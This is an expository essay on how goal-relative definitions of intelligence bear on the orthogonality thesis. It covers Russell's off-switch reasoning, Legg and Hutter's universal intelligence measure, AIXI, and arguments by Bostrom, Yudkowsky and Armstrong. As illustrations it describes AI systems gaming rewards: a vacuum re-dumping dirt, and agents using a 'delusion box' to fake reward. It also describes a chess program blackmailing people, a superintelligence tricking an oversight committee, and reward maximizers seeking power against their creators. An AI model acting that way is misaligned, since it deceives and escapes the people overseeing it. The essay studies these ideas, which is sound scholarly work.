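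Simon is also known for the idea of satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough instead of calculating the best one. This is a more modest standard of rationality than maximizing expected utility, but it is just as neutral about goals, since an agent can satisfice in pursuit of any goal, including making paperclips.

One objection is that people do deliberate about ends. Aristotle's doctor may not ask whether to heal a patient, but she can ask whether to go on being a doctor. Simon could reply that she is then treating medicine as a means and testing it against something else she wants, such as a happy family life, which she can question only by relying on some further value. On this view, reason can show that a person's ends conflict, or that an end is impossible or requires too great a sacrifice. It gives no grounds for rejecting an end to an agent like the maximizer,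 which has a single, achievable end and no other values to weigh against it.

Simon's logical point leaves open whether reason can discover an "ought" in some other way. Nobody derives the rules of logic from observations either, yet most people think it irrational to reject them. Some philosophers hold that a few truths about what is worth doing are similar, in that anyone who understands them properly can see that they are true. If so, the maximizer is missing something that reason could supply. Simon's view of reason is therefore disputed. Because the textbook definition is only a choice about how to use a word, engineers can adopt it without believing that Simon was right, and its success in engineering is not evidence that he was. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) uses the same instrumental conception of intelligence and acknowledges that it is only one of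 a family of conceptions.

### Russell's objection to the standard model

In what Russell and Norvig call the "standard model", people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimizes it. The model is also common outside AI, for example in economics, statistics and control theory. Russell, now its best-known critic, expects it to become "progressively untenable" in real-world applications because people cannot specify their objectives completely and correctly.

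In one of the textbook's examples, a self-driving car whose only objective is safety would never leave the garage. In another, a vacuum cleaner scored by how much dirt it collects can dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. A chess program clever enough to act beyond the board might blackmail its opponent, or bribe the audience to make distracting noises. Russell and Norvig say such behaviour would not be "unintelligent" or "insane", because it follows logically from making winning the only objective. They also say that the more intelligent a system with a wrong objective is, the worse the consequences are. This assumes that a system can become more intelligent while its objective stays wrong, much as Bostrom's thesis allows.

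In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposed a replacement based on three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The textbook's fourth edition adopts the same approach. Its preface says that earlier editions assumed the designers supply the objective, and that the new edition no longer assumes the system knows it. The book acknowledges, however, that almost all of its technical material still belongs to the standard model.

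In the factory example, Agent C wants whatever the factory's owner wants but is uncertain what that is. It thinks the owner is equally likely to have Agent A's utilities or Agent B's. Running the factory is worth 900 in one case and −1,100 in the other, an average of −100, while switching it off is worth 0. Suppose Agent C can also ask the owner, who answers honestly, but the delay would reduce the value of either outcome by 50. The owner is equally likely to say to run the factory or to switch it off, so asking is worth half of 900, minus 50, which is 400. Agent C therefore asks, because this is more than it expects from running the factory or switching it off without asking.

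Agent C asks because the answer is worth more than the delay, just as a careful pedestrian looks before crossing, so nobody had to program it to be polite. It would stop deferring if it were no longer uncertain. Even an agent 99% sure that the owner cared only about paperclips would go ahead, because it would expect 880 from running the factory and 841 from asking. Russell and Norvig similarly report that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective.

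This greatly changes what engineers should build, but it does not seem to change what intelligence is. Agent C uses the same formula as Agents A and B and reasons no better or worse than they do. Russell's definitions in *Human Compatible* support this reading. He calls machines intelligent to the extent that they can be expected to achieve their own objectives, and *beneficial* to the extent that they can be expected to achieve ours. His warning about highly intelligent machines with the wrong objectives would make no sense if serving human preferences were part of intelligence.

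Agent C is not a reviser either. It may change its plans completely when it learns more about the owner, but its final goal is always to do what the owner wants. It tries to learn what the owner's preferences are, which is a question of fact, but never considers whether they are worth satisfying. If the owner turned out to want nothing but paperclips, Agent C would make them as single-mindedly as Agent A.

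Questions about ends arise again when a machine serves more than one person. Russell and Norvig concede that people may not have consistent preferences, either individually or as a group, so it may be unclear what a machine should do for them. Somebody then has to decide whose preferences count and how much. That question can't be settled by learning more about what each person wants, or by applying the expected-utility formula, which requires a utility function as an input.

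## The universal intelligence measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter score an agent across every reward scheme that a computer could run, so they don't have to choose a single utility function. This turns their definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments into an exact formula, which also specifies whose goals count.

### How the formula works

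The measure uses the standard reinforcement learning set-up, in which an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent repeatedly guesses how many heads will come up on two coins. Its action is the guess, the observation is how the coins land, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. An agent that keeps count may detect a bias in the coins and change its guess.

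The agent (written π) is any rule that gives a probability for each possible action, given everything that has happened so far. Legg and Hutter don't restrict what is inside the agent, so a human pushing buttons would qualify. The environment (written μ) is a similar rule that gives a probability for each observation and reward.

Legg and Hutter (2006) use a reward signal in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* because building a goal into the agent would limit it to that one goal, and describing the goal in words would only work for agents that understand language. In a narrow sense, the agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible. But an environment can give rewards for winning a game, solving a puzzle or anything else, so in a broader sense the goal is flexible and, as they write, "implicitly defined by the environment".

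An agent's success in one environment is the total reward it can expect to collect there:

V = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …)

Here r₁ is the reward on the first turn, r₂ the reward on the second, and so on. E is the expected value over all the ways the interaction could go. Researchers often keep such a sum finite by discounting later rewards. With a discount rate of 0.95, a reward 10 turns away counts for about 60% of an immediate one, and a reward 100 turns away for less than 1%. Legg and Hutter reject this because an agent with that discount rate plans only about 20 turns ahead, and some tasks need more foresight. They instead allow only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, so V is always between 0 and 1.

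Legg and Hutter then combine an agent's results from every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have the same weight. They give simpler environments more weight, in line with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They argue that intelligence tests already depend on this principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next number.

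Legg and Hutter measure simplicity with Kolmogorov complexity (written K), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print it, while a long random string has a high K. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2^(−K). An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024. A complex environment can still be easy, since it could have an intricate structure but give the full reward whatever the agent does.

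The agent's universal intelligence (written Υ, the Greek letter upsilon) is the weighted sum of its results:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, because no program can compute K in every case.

### A toy calculation

Suppose there are only three environments, with descriptions of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody can compute the real weights.

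The first environment rewards making paperclips, and the second rewards leaving the wire uncut. The third gives half of its reward for paperclips and half for staples. One agent, the learner, has no preferred activity. It finds out what each environment rewards, loses some reward through early mistakes, and earns 0.8 in each. The other agent makes paperclips in every environment and earns 1, 0 and 0.5 respectively.

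| Environment | Weight | Learner earns | Adds to score | Paperclip-maker earns | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 1/2 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Uncut wire | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Paperclips and staples | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| Total | | | 0.70 | | 0.5625 |

The learner scores higher although it is worse at making paperclips. The paperclip-maker scores 0.5625 whether it is not intelligent enough to realize that the second environment rewards uncut wire, or understands this and doesn't care.

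### AIXI and the two ends of the scale

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, has the highest possible score. It starts by assigning each computable environment a prior probability of 2^(−K) of being the one it is in. After each turn, it updates these probabilities to fit what it has observed, then chooses the action with the highest expected reward across all possible futures. This is the textbook expected-utility calculation, with reward as the utility and a prior that favors simpler environments.

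AIXI gets the top score because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had designed around AIXI. Nobody could build AIXI, because it depends on K and would need an impossible amount of computation even if K were known, but it still serves as a theoretical limit. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026) describes a continuum of machine intelligence that runs past human-level AI and superintelligence to an endpoint called "Universal AI". Legg and Hutter are among its co-authors.

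Legg and Hutter also rank some simpler agents. IBM's Deep Blue scores very low because chess is complex enough to have a small weight and Deep Blue fails at nearly everything else. The imagined chess program would score low for the same reason. Even a simple agent that records which actions have led to reward after each observation scores higher, since it can exploit basic patterns in many environments. An agent that also plans two turns ahead generally does better. Legg and Hutter don't know how a human would score, but they suggest the score might not be very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialized for information from human senses.

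Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the lowest possible score belongs to AIXI's "twin sister", which tries to collect as little reward as possible. This is as hard as collecting as much as possible, because replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns one task into the other. AIXI and its twin reason equally well, but they get the highest and lowest possible scores because they have opposite goals. Legg and Hutter make an exception for agents "actively trying to perform badly" when they describe an agent that acts at random as the least intelligent, but their formula doesn't.

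### Whose goals the measure counts

The formula has no term for what the agent wants. The score depends only on how the agent behaves in each environment, and the environment defines success. The measure therefore captures the any-goal reading of "achieving goals". It combines how well an agent can pursue a goal set from outside with how willing it is to do so. For AIXI, the own-goal reading gives a similar result, because its only goal is reward. An agent with a different final goal loses points wherever that goal conflicts with the reward.

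However, an agent with its own final goal may earn reward as a means to that goal. Suppose the paperclip-maker in the toy example believed that the examiners would give a large factory to any agent with a high score. It might then leave the wire uncut and make staples when required. If it was good at working out what each environment rewarded, it could match or beat the learner's 0.70. If it thought that nothing depended on the reward, it would have no reason to earn it. Its score therefore depends partly on what it believes reward will lead to, and a low score would not show that it reasoned badly.

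The reviser, which asks whether its final goals are worth having, can lose points in the same way. If an environment rewards cruelty, the reviser might refuse to be cruel on moral grounds, while the maximizer might refuse because cruelty would take time away from making paperclips. Both would earn nothing there. The measure gives an agent no credit for turning down a reward for a good reason, so it doesn't support critics of the orthogonality thesis who think that judging one's goals is part of intelligence.

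Legg and Hutter say that an agent without an objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. This doesn't really fit the aimless predictor, since anyone can check and use its forecasts. If its forecasts count as actions, the predictor scores well in environments that reward accuracy, but elsewhere it gets reward only by chance.

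In their 2006 paper, Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the environment is an odd place to put the reward. They note that a universe doesn't reward anyone, and that in humans the equivalent is built in, like the pain of touching something hot. But an agent with complete control over its own reward could give itself the maximum all the time. They say that the "most accurate framework" would have a separate goal system, which interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly, but they leave this out for simplicity. Adding it would not make the measure more sensitive to what an agent wants, as long as the examiner still chose the goal system.

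### Dependence on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so K depends on the choice of reference machine, a simple theoretical computer that can run any program. Switching to another machine changes K by at most a constant, because a fixed translation program lets either machine run the other's programs.

This is reassuring when comparing very long strings, but less so for the weights in the intelligence measure. A difference of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million, and even a few bits can reverse a ranking. Suppose that on a different machine the three toy environments take 1, 4 and 4 bits to describe, instead of 1, 2 and 3. The learner now scores 0.50 and the paperclip-maker about 0.53, although neither has changed its behaviour. The choice of machine therefore affects how much each goal counts.

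Legg and Hutter recognized this problem in 2007, but they expected that switching from one simple machine to another would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter later showed how much difference an unfavourable machine can make, using what they call a "dogmatic prior". They take any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, and imagine an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy. If the agent ever departs from it, the agent enters what they call "hell" and gets no reward from then on. A suitable reference machine gives this environment a very high weight.

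An AIXI built on such a machine starts out almost certain that disobedience leads to hell. Experience can't correct this belief, because the threatening environment looks exactly like a normal one until the agent disobeys. If AIXI is 99% sure of the threat, its expected reward for departing from the policy is at most about 0.01, so it will follow the policy as long as it expects more reward than that from doing so. In one case, the policy is to predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly. AIXI follows it and is right a third of the time, worse than guessing at random.

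Leike and Hutter draw several conclusions about the measure:

- However one sets up the measure, there is a version of AIXI, built on a different machine, that scores arbitrarily close to the minimum.
- For any version of AIXI, there is a way to set up the measure so that it scores close to 0 while some other agents score close to 1.
- Any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitable machine.

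The last result applies even to the device that only sits on the floor, which on some machine would be almost as intelligent as an agent can be. Leike and Hutter conclude that intelligence as Legg and Hutter's formula measures it is "entirely subjective", and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. The proofs show that the choice of machine can matter enormously, but not that it does for every reasonable choice. Excluding bad machines, however, requires a standard for good ones. One suggestion is to allow only machines that short programs can translate to and from a trusted machine, but someone must still choose the trusted machine. Leike and Hutter also discuss a 2010 attempt to find the most natural machines mathematically, which failed because the probability distribution it required does not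 exist.

AIXI would do better if it explored more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the finding that AIXI can fail to learn to act optimally if it starts with a bad prior, and says that good exploration methods reduce the problem. However, Leike and Hutter describe an agent that eventually does well with any reference machine, but only by taking actions it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. More exploration also improves only the agent, and the measure still depends just as much on the reference machine.

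### An approximate test

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a practical test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), to see whether the measure behaves sensibly on an ordinary reference machine. For that machine they adapted BF, a programming language with eight symbols. Their software generates random BF programs and uses each as an environment, so it doesn't need to calculate K. Short programs come up more often than long ones, which takes the place of the weights. The test discards any program that takes more than 1,000 steps on a single turn.

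In this test, rewards range from −100 to +100. The first bit of each program determines whether its rewards are reversed, and Legg and Veness ran every program both ways. An agent that acts at random scores zero on average, because its gains in one version cancel its losses in the other.

Except for MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI that needed a lot of computation, they tested each agent on 10,000 sampled programs. After 100,000 turns per environment, the scores were in the order they had expected. The random agent scored lowest, followed by an agent that ignores its observations and mostly repeats whichever action has earned the highest average reward. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, did better, and MC-AIXI scored highest. With fewer turns, all the scores fell, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learns slowly. Giving it more computation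 for planning consistently raised its score.

The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed details of the reference machine, such as the number of symbols on its tape. This suggests that Leike and Hutter's contrived cases are not typical, but the evidence is limited because Legg and Veness tried only variations of one machine. They note that a language designed for lists would favour environments built around lists, while one designed for logic would favour logical rules. They also accept that such a test can only show that the definition behaves as expected, not prove it correct.

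All the agents except the random one were designed to seek reward, so the results are weak evidence about agents with other goals. However, an agent that ignored reward would act the same way in both versions of every environment, and under the scoring method its gains and losses would cancel out. A paperclip maximizer that saw no use for reward would therefore get an AIQ of zero on average, the same as the random agent, even if it had worked out exactly how each environment operated.

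### Utility functions instead of reward

Other researchers have kept AIXI's method of reasoning but replaced the external reward with a utility function inside the agent. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of such agents, describes Laurent Orseau's "utility agent", which starts with a utility function and tries to maximize its future utility. *AIXIjs* calls these agents "fully autonomous" because they don't depend on an outside reward, but their autonomy is limited because they don't choose their utility function.

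Orseau also designed knowledge-seeking agents, whose utility comes from learning about their environment, for example by reducing their uncertainty. Such an agent might understand an environment better than AIXI does, because it never trades exploration for reward. It could still score low on Legg and Hutter's measure, since it might learn exactly where the reward is and not collect it.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes a problem that Orseau and Mark Ring found with several of these designs. They imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its own observations. A reward-seeking agent could use the box to make its reward appear to be the maximum. Ring and Orseau argue, without a complete proof, that agents seeking reward, a particular goal or accurate predictions would all choose to use it. Knowledge-seeking agents would not do so consistently. Moving the goal inside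 the agent is therefore not enough to keep it directed at the outside world, because an agent whose utility depends on its observations may prefer seeing paperclips to making them.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a general mathematical treatment of AIXI with other utility functions. Maximizing reward would arguably lead AIXI to seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever form the reward took. Partly for safety, then, Wyeth and Hutter want agents whose final goals people can specify. In their version, a utility function assigns a number to each possible history of the agent's actions and observations. The agent still uses the same universal prior and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility.

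They prove that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function. Continuity roughly means that what happens in the very distant future makes almost no difference. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. For example, suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it on turn t is worth 1 − 1/t. The agent should press it eventually, but waiting one more turn is always better. A utility function that counts paperclips without limit isn't continuous either, although one that gives later paperclips less and less weight can be.

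Wyeth and Hutter also had to decide how to treat hypotheses that stop making predictions. AIXI's prior includes programs that predict the first part of a history and then stop, and AIXI has no general way to exclude them. These programs leave some probability unassigned to any continuation. Some researchers interpret it as the chance that the agent dies, so the utility function must also give a value to histories that end. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it could instead represent complete ignorance about what comes next. Their calculation then assumes the worst possible continuation, though they acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify such pessimism. For ordinary rewards that are never negative and can be zero, the two approaches give the same answer.

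The own-goal reading applies again to these agents, and it provides no common scale for agents with different goals. Wyeth and Hutter don't need a common scale because they are only describing optimal agents. Legg and Hutter want to rank agents, so they apply the same set of rewards to all of them.

### Whether reward is enough

The measure assumes that a stream of numbers can represent any goal worth testing. Sutton's similar "reward hypothesis" is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single numerical signal. Chen lists reward optimization as one of six representative definitions of intelligence.

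In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further, proposing that the abilities people associate with intelligence, including perception, language, social intelligence and generalization, could all arise from maximizing reward in a sufficiently rich environment. One of their examples is an agent rewarded for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, use tools, persuade people to help or invent new technology. Unlike Legg and Hutter's formula, which measures intelligence, this is a hypothesis about how intelligence arises. An agent could in principle score highly on the formula without having learned its abilities from reward.

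Peter Vamplew and co-authors replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022). A scalar reward is a single number. They argued that natural and artificial agents often have several objectives, and that a model of intelligence should represent these separately. For example, a factory owner might refuse to accept any added risk to the night watchman, no matter how many more paperclips the factory could make. But if one number covers both paperclips and injuries, and paperclips count for anything, then some small enough risk of injury is worth taking to make more paperclips. Vamplew and co-authors also argued that relying on a single reward creates unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

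The mathematics partly supports both sides. According to Wyeth and Hutter, researchers have identified conditions under which a sum of rewards can represent an agent's preferences. If an agent refuses all trade-offs between safety and paperclips, its preferences violate the usual conditions for representing preferences by a single number. Wyeth and Hutter add that the results on reward typically depend on simplifying assumptions that don't hold for AIXI, whose environments can depend on the entire history. This is one reason to prefer general utility functions, but they still assign each history a single number, so they do not answer Vamplew and co-authors' objection.

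Neither side in this debate requires an intelligent agent to choose its goals well. Using several numbers instead of one would let an examiner set more complicated goals, but the examiner would still be the one choosing them. In the pebble example, much as in Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an agent might develop sophisticated abilities in pursuit of something that hardly anyone would think worth the effort.

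## Whether goal-relative definitions make the orthogonality thesis true by stipulation

A silly final goal does not make a machine less intelligent under any of the goal-relative definitions described so far. Some critics conclude that the orthogonality thesis is true only because its supporters chose a convenient meaning for "intelligence". If so, the thesis gives no information about the machines people might build.

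### The charge

The charge reconstructs Bostrom's reasoning in three steps:

1. Intelligence is roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning.
2. Instrumental reasoning can serve any goal.
3. So more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

All three steps are close to what Bostrom wrote in 2012. He introduces the first with "For our purposes", which marks it as a stipulation, and states the second in a single sentence. If the second step is just part of what "instrumental" means, the conclusion is true by definition, like the statement that bachelors are unmarried.

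*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) treats the first step as a choice that reflects values, since the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing could instead be counted as a form of intelligence. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), classical decision theory assumes the separation, because it uses independent variables for what an agent knows and what it values. The two agents in the paperclip factory illustrate this, since they had the same probabilities but different utilities.

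Bostrom chose this meaning because instrumental reasoning matters most for predicting what a system will do. A powerful machine can change the world even if philosophers would call it irrational. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) answers the charge that the argument for existential risk mixes two notions of intelligence. It goes further than Bostrom, proposing to treat all intelligence as instrumental until someone finds a clear example of an aspect that serves no goal. These are good reasons for using the word as Bostrom does, but they don't support the second step.

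The second step can mean two things. It can mean that the idea of instrumental reasoning doesn't restrict the goal, so "a brilliant planner who wants only paperclips" is not a contradiction, which does follow from the definition. It can also mean that, for any goal, there could be a system that plans brilliantly in pursuit of it. That doesn't follow, because something can be impossible even when the definition allows it. For example, no flying bird could weigh ten tonnes, though the definition of a flying bird doesn't limit its weight.

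Leaving goals out of the definition of intelligence isn't enough to show that any level of intelligence is logically compatible with any goal. Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, compares the orthogonality thesis to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorizations because there are so many whole numbers. The definition of a whole number doesn't mention factorizations, yet a theorem rules this out. Geraschenko suspects that other theorems could show that great cognitive power restricts an agent's goals, although he doesn't offer one.

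### What Bostrom argues for

Bostrom also answers an objection that his definition doesn't settle, which is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to hold certain beliefs about what is good, and those beliefs would motivate it. If David Hume was right that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without some desire, the objection fails.

Bostrom gives three ways the thesis could still be true if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override any motivation that comes from its beliefs. It might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the motivating beliefs. Or it might be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to a belief or a desire. Each is a claim about possible minds and could be false, so Bostrom is doing more than defining a word. But he doesn't show that such minds are possible. The first suggestion, for example, assumes that an overriding desire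 for paperclips can exist alongside great intelligence, which is close to what a critic denies.

Bostrom relies more on his definition in an example he takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man need not be unintelligent, since he could be excellent at prediction and planning.

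Bostrom treats morality in the same way. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, he argues, an agent might plan superbly without the faculty for understanding them. Bostrom can call such an agent intelligent, but his definition doesn't establish that one could exist, because the ability to plan and the ability to understand those facts might always develop together.

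### A world in which the thesis is false

An invented world shows how the orthogonality thesis could be false even under a goal-relative definition of intelligence. People there can make thinking machines only by growing crystals. Small crystals plan badly and want all sorts of things. Any crystal large enough to plan well wants only to tend gardens, because of the way its layers form, and nobody can prevent this. The inhabitants use the own-goal reading of intelligence, so they place each crystal in ten different surroundings and count how often it achieves its goal.

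| Crystal | Final goal | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Paperclips | 2 |
| Small | Stacks of stones | 3 |
| Small | Gardens | 2 |
| Large | Gardens | 9 |

The definition still doesn't favour any goal, and the large crystal scores higher only because it achieves its goal more often. But every highly intelligent agent that can exist in this world has the same final goal, so the orthogonality thesis is false there. A highly intelligent paperclip-maker can't exist in this world, even though the idea of one isn't contradictory.

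Bostrom could reply that his thesis is about logically possible agents, including those that this world's laws of nature forbid. The crystals would then no longer be a counterexample, but the thesis would also give the inhabitants no reason to worry about paperclips. The charge of triviality is most convincing against this version of the thesis.

A goal-relative definition of intelligence leaves four questions open about real agents: whether a highly intelligent agent with a given bizarre goal can physically exist, whether people could build or train one, whether it would keep its goal, and how closely intelligence and goals are correlated in practice. The answers can differ. For example, a highly intelligent agent that wants paperclips could exist even if every such agent switched to wanting gardens within a week. If highly intelligent agents could want anything but nearly always wanted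 gardens, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis would be true, and an agent's intelligence would still be a good guide to its goal.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis more cautiously, claiming that great intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goal. If some large crystals in the invented world wanted gardens and others wanted stacks of stones, the cautious version would be true there, but Bostrom's would be false because no large crystal could want paperclips. The cautious version might be enough for safety purposes, since villagers would have good reason to check what each crystal wanted if the stone-stackers tended to bury villages.

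### From assigned goals to final goals

On the any-goal reading, the inhabitants would instead score crystals on tasks set by an examiner. Suppose the examiner rewards success with seeds. A large crystal wants seeds for its garden, so it makes paperclips, stacks stones and does nearly everything else well. Its high score guarantees that it can serve assigned goals, but doesn't measure its final goal, which is still gardens. The any-goal reading therefore doesn't make the thesis true by definition either. Deriving the thesis from a high score takes a further argument that an agent could want for its own sake anything it can do for a reward.

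In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article for the website Arbital, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. Yudkowsky argues that the payment gives people a reason to plan but isn't part of the plan, so an agent that simply wanted paperclips could make the same calculations without being paid.

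This step fails in the crystal world, where large crystals make paperclips for seeds but cannot want them for their own sake. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on real minds being different from the crystals. He accepts that it needs support of this kind, since he says the thesis is meant to be "empirically-true-in-practice, not true-by-definition". He distinguishes two forms of it:

- The weak form says that because people could work out how to make lots of paperclips, some possible agent pursues that goal.
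- The strong form says that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or defective, and that the only difficulty in creating its intelligence is the difficulty of the goal itself.

Yudkowsky also says the strong form would be false if an agent could keep wanting paperclips only through a defect that stopped it from noticing how pointless they are and also made it worse at planning. A superintelligence that made paperclips for pay would not need the defect, so it could be more intelligent. The strong form would also be less plausible if agents found it especially hard to ensure that they kept wanting paperclips. A definition of intelligence can't rule out either possibility.

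In the comments under Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky makes the claim more precise, suggesting that it is true if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95% as efficient at thinking as any other agent with the same resources, and about as technologically advanced. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objects to Yudkowsky's 99% confidence in the thesis. He thinks the only robust argument for it concerns agents with unlimited computing power, and so doesn't address efficiency. For example, systems that only want to expand their own influence might have an advantage, or it might take extra resources to direct an AI at anything beyond its own sensory data. He would call the thesis very likely if it required only 50% efficiency. He also thinks human values are more likely than paperclips to be an unworkable goal, so it might be bad news if the thesis were false.

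The article acknowledges that one of its arguments proves too much. The argument is that the space of possible minds is so large that it seems bound to contain a mind with almost any goal. The same reasoning suggests that some highly capable mind believes that 2 + 2 = 5. The size of the space doesn't show that a mind with a given feature would work well.

### Armstrong's efficient agents

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong tries to defend the thesis without relying on the word "intelligence", which he thinks has too many connotations. He uses "intelligent agent" to mean the same as "efficient agent", one that can effectively achieve its goals in general situations. A critic who denies that a paperclip maximizer is truly intelligent can still agree that it is efficient, which avoids a quarrel over words. But the table would stay the same if the crystals were scored for "efficiency"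 instead, so Armstrong also needs to show that efficient agents with strange goals can exist.

Armstrong begins with AIXI, the theoretical reward-maximizer, which works with any reward signal. A theoretical agent could therefore pursue any measurable goal superbly. AIXI is impossible to build, so Armstrong imagines a similar super-agent whose goal is, for example, to make paperclips, and which designs the most effective paperclip-making AI that could exist in our universe. He argues that the designer can be impossible as long as its design would work.

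In the crystal world, the best design the super-agent could find would be a small crystal that succeeds twice in ten attempts. Even a perfect search may find only a poor design if nothing better exists. Armstrong's case therefore depends on facts about our world. He says a critic would have to believe that three things are true of some goal: a society that desperately wanted to build an efficient agent with that goal would fail, even with huge resources and a million years; no training or evolution could produce such an agent; and a rich society highly motivated to achieve the goal could not do so itself. Armstrong thinks the last claim contradicts everything we know about human nature.

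He is probably right that a rich society could make a lot of paperclips, but its members might do it only for money. To turn an instrumental goal into a final one, Armstrong suggests combining two parts in a single AI, which he compares to a gunman and a hostage. The first checks whether the AI is making progress towards the goal and punishes the second if it isn't. The second does the planning and wants only to avoid punishment. Paperclips are then a means for the planner but the final goal of the whole system.

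Armstrong makes a similar argument about superintelligence using an Oracle, an AI that accurately answers questions about the world. If people could build one, they could connect it to a human-level AI whose goal was to make paperclips. The human-level AI would use the Oracle to find out which of its options would produce the most paperclips and choose that option. Together they would be a superintelligence with paperclips as its final goal.

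The same method would work in the crystal world if a large crystal gave honest advice to a small one that wanted paperclips. To keep the thesis false there, we have to add a rule that large crystals can't be used in this way. Needing this rule makes the invented world look more contrived, and is the best reason to doubt that ours is like it. But the rule isn't absurd, because a crystal that foresaw paperclip factories replacing its gardens would have a reason to lie. Armstrong admits a similar limit to another of his proposals, in which a committee of human-level AIs checks a superintelligence's actions. The proposal fails if the superintelligence is clever enough to trick any such committee.

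Armstrong considers two ways the thesis could fail for superintelligences that people design. Under "convergence", they would all have one of a small set of goals. Under "incompleteness", they could have many goals, but none from certain large categories. He argues that convergence is very unlikely, because designers who suspected it would do everything they could to prevent it. He accepts that this argument is weaker against incompleteness, and that incompleteness would be enough to refute the thesis. He says his arguments make the thesis more likely for agents that people could build, but don't prove it.

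Armstrong calls the thesis "trivially true" for agents that maximize a utility function written by programmers, since the programmers can replace that function with any other. He doesn't base his argument on these agents, because many other possible designs, including neural networks, have no separate utility function to replace.

### Accepted exceptions

Supporters of the thesis accept some exceptions besides Bostrom's mind that urgently wants to be stupid. Armstrong writes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". An agent might want to impress people who would like it to be less efficient, or to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself (roughly, a truth that version's system of reasoning cannot prove). Armstrong also excludes goals that are too complex to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to check each time. All these goals either refer to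 the agent's own intelligence or are too complex for it to handle. None is excluded for being pointless or cruel, so the exceptions don't rule out the paperclip maximizer.

Other exceptions depend on how agents treat each other. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe how a machine might change its final goal so that others trust it. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human breadth and level of ability.) Suppose a paperclip maximizer would gain 100 paperclips if Alice cooperated, and it promises her a reward that would reduce that gain by 20. Once she has cooperated, it would have more paperclips if it broke the promise. Alice foresees this, so she refuses to cooperate.

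The machine could solve the problem by visibly rewriting its final goal so that breaking a promise counts as losing 50 paperclips. It would then prefer paying Alice, which leaves it with 80, to cheating her, which would be worth only 50. Alice cooperates, and the machine gets 80 paperclips instead of none. Judged by its original goal, it was right to stop caring only about paperclips. A more intelligent machine might notice more opportunities of this kind, so its final goal could depend on its intelligence.

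A machine benefits from changing its goals only if others can at least partly see those goals and their treatment of it matters to the machine. A machine far more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to change its goals, and Miller and colleagues think the full orthogonality thesis applies to it. A machine with a few powerful rivals would probably make some changes. Many similar machines in extreme competition might all give up most of their original goals and end up with nearly the same one, suited to survival.

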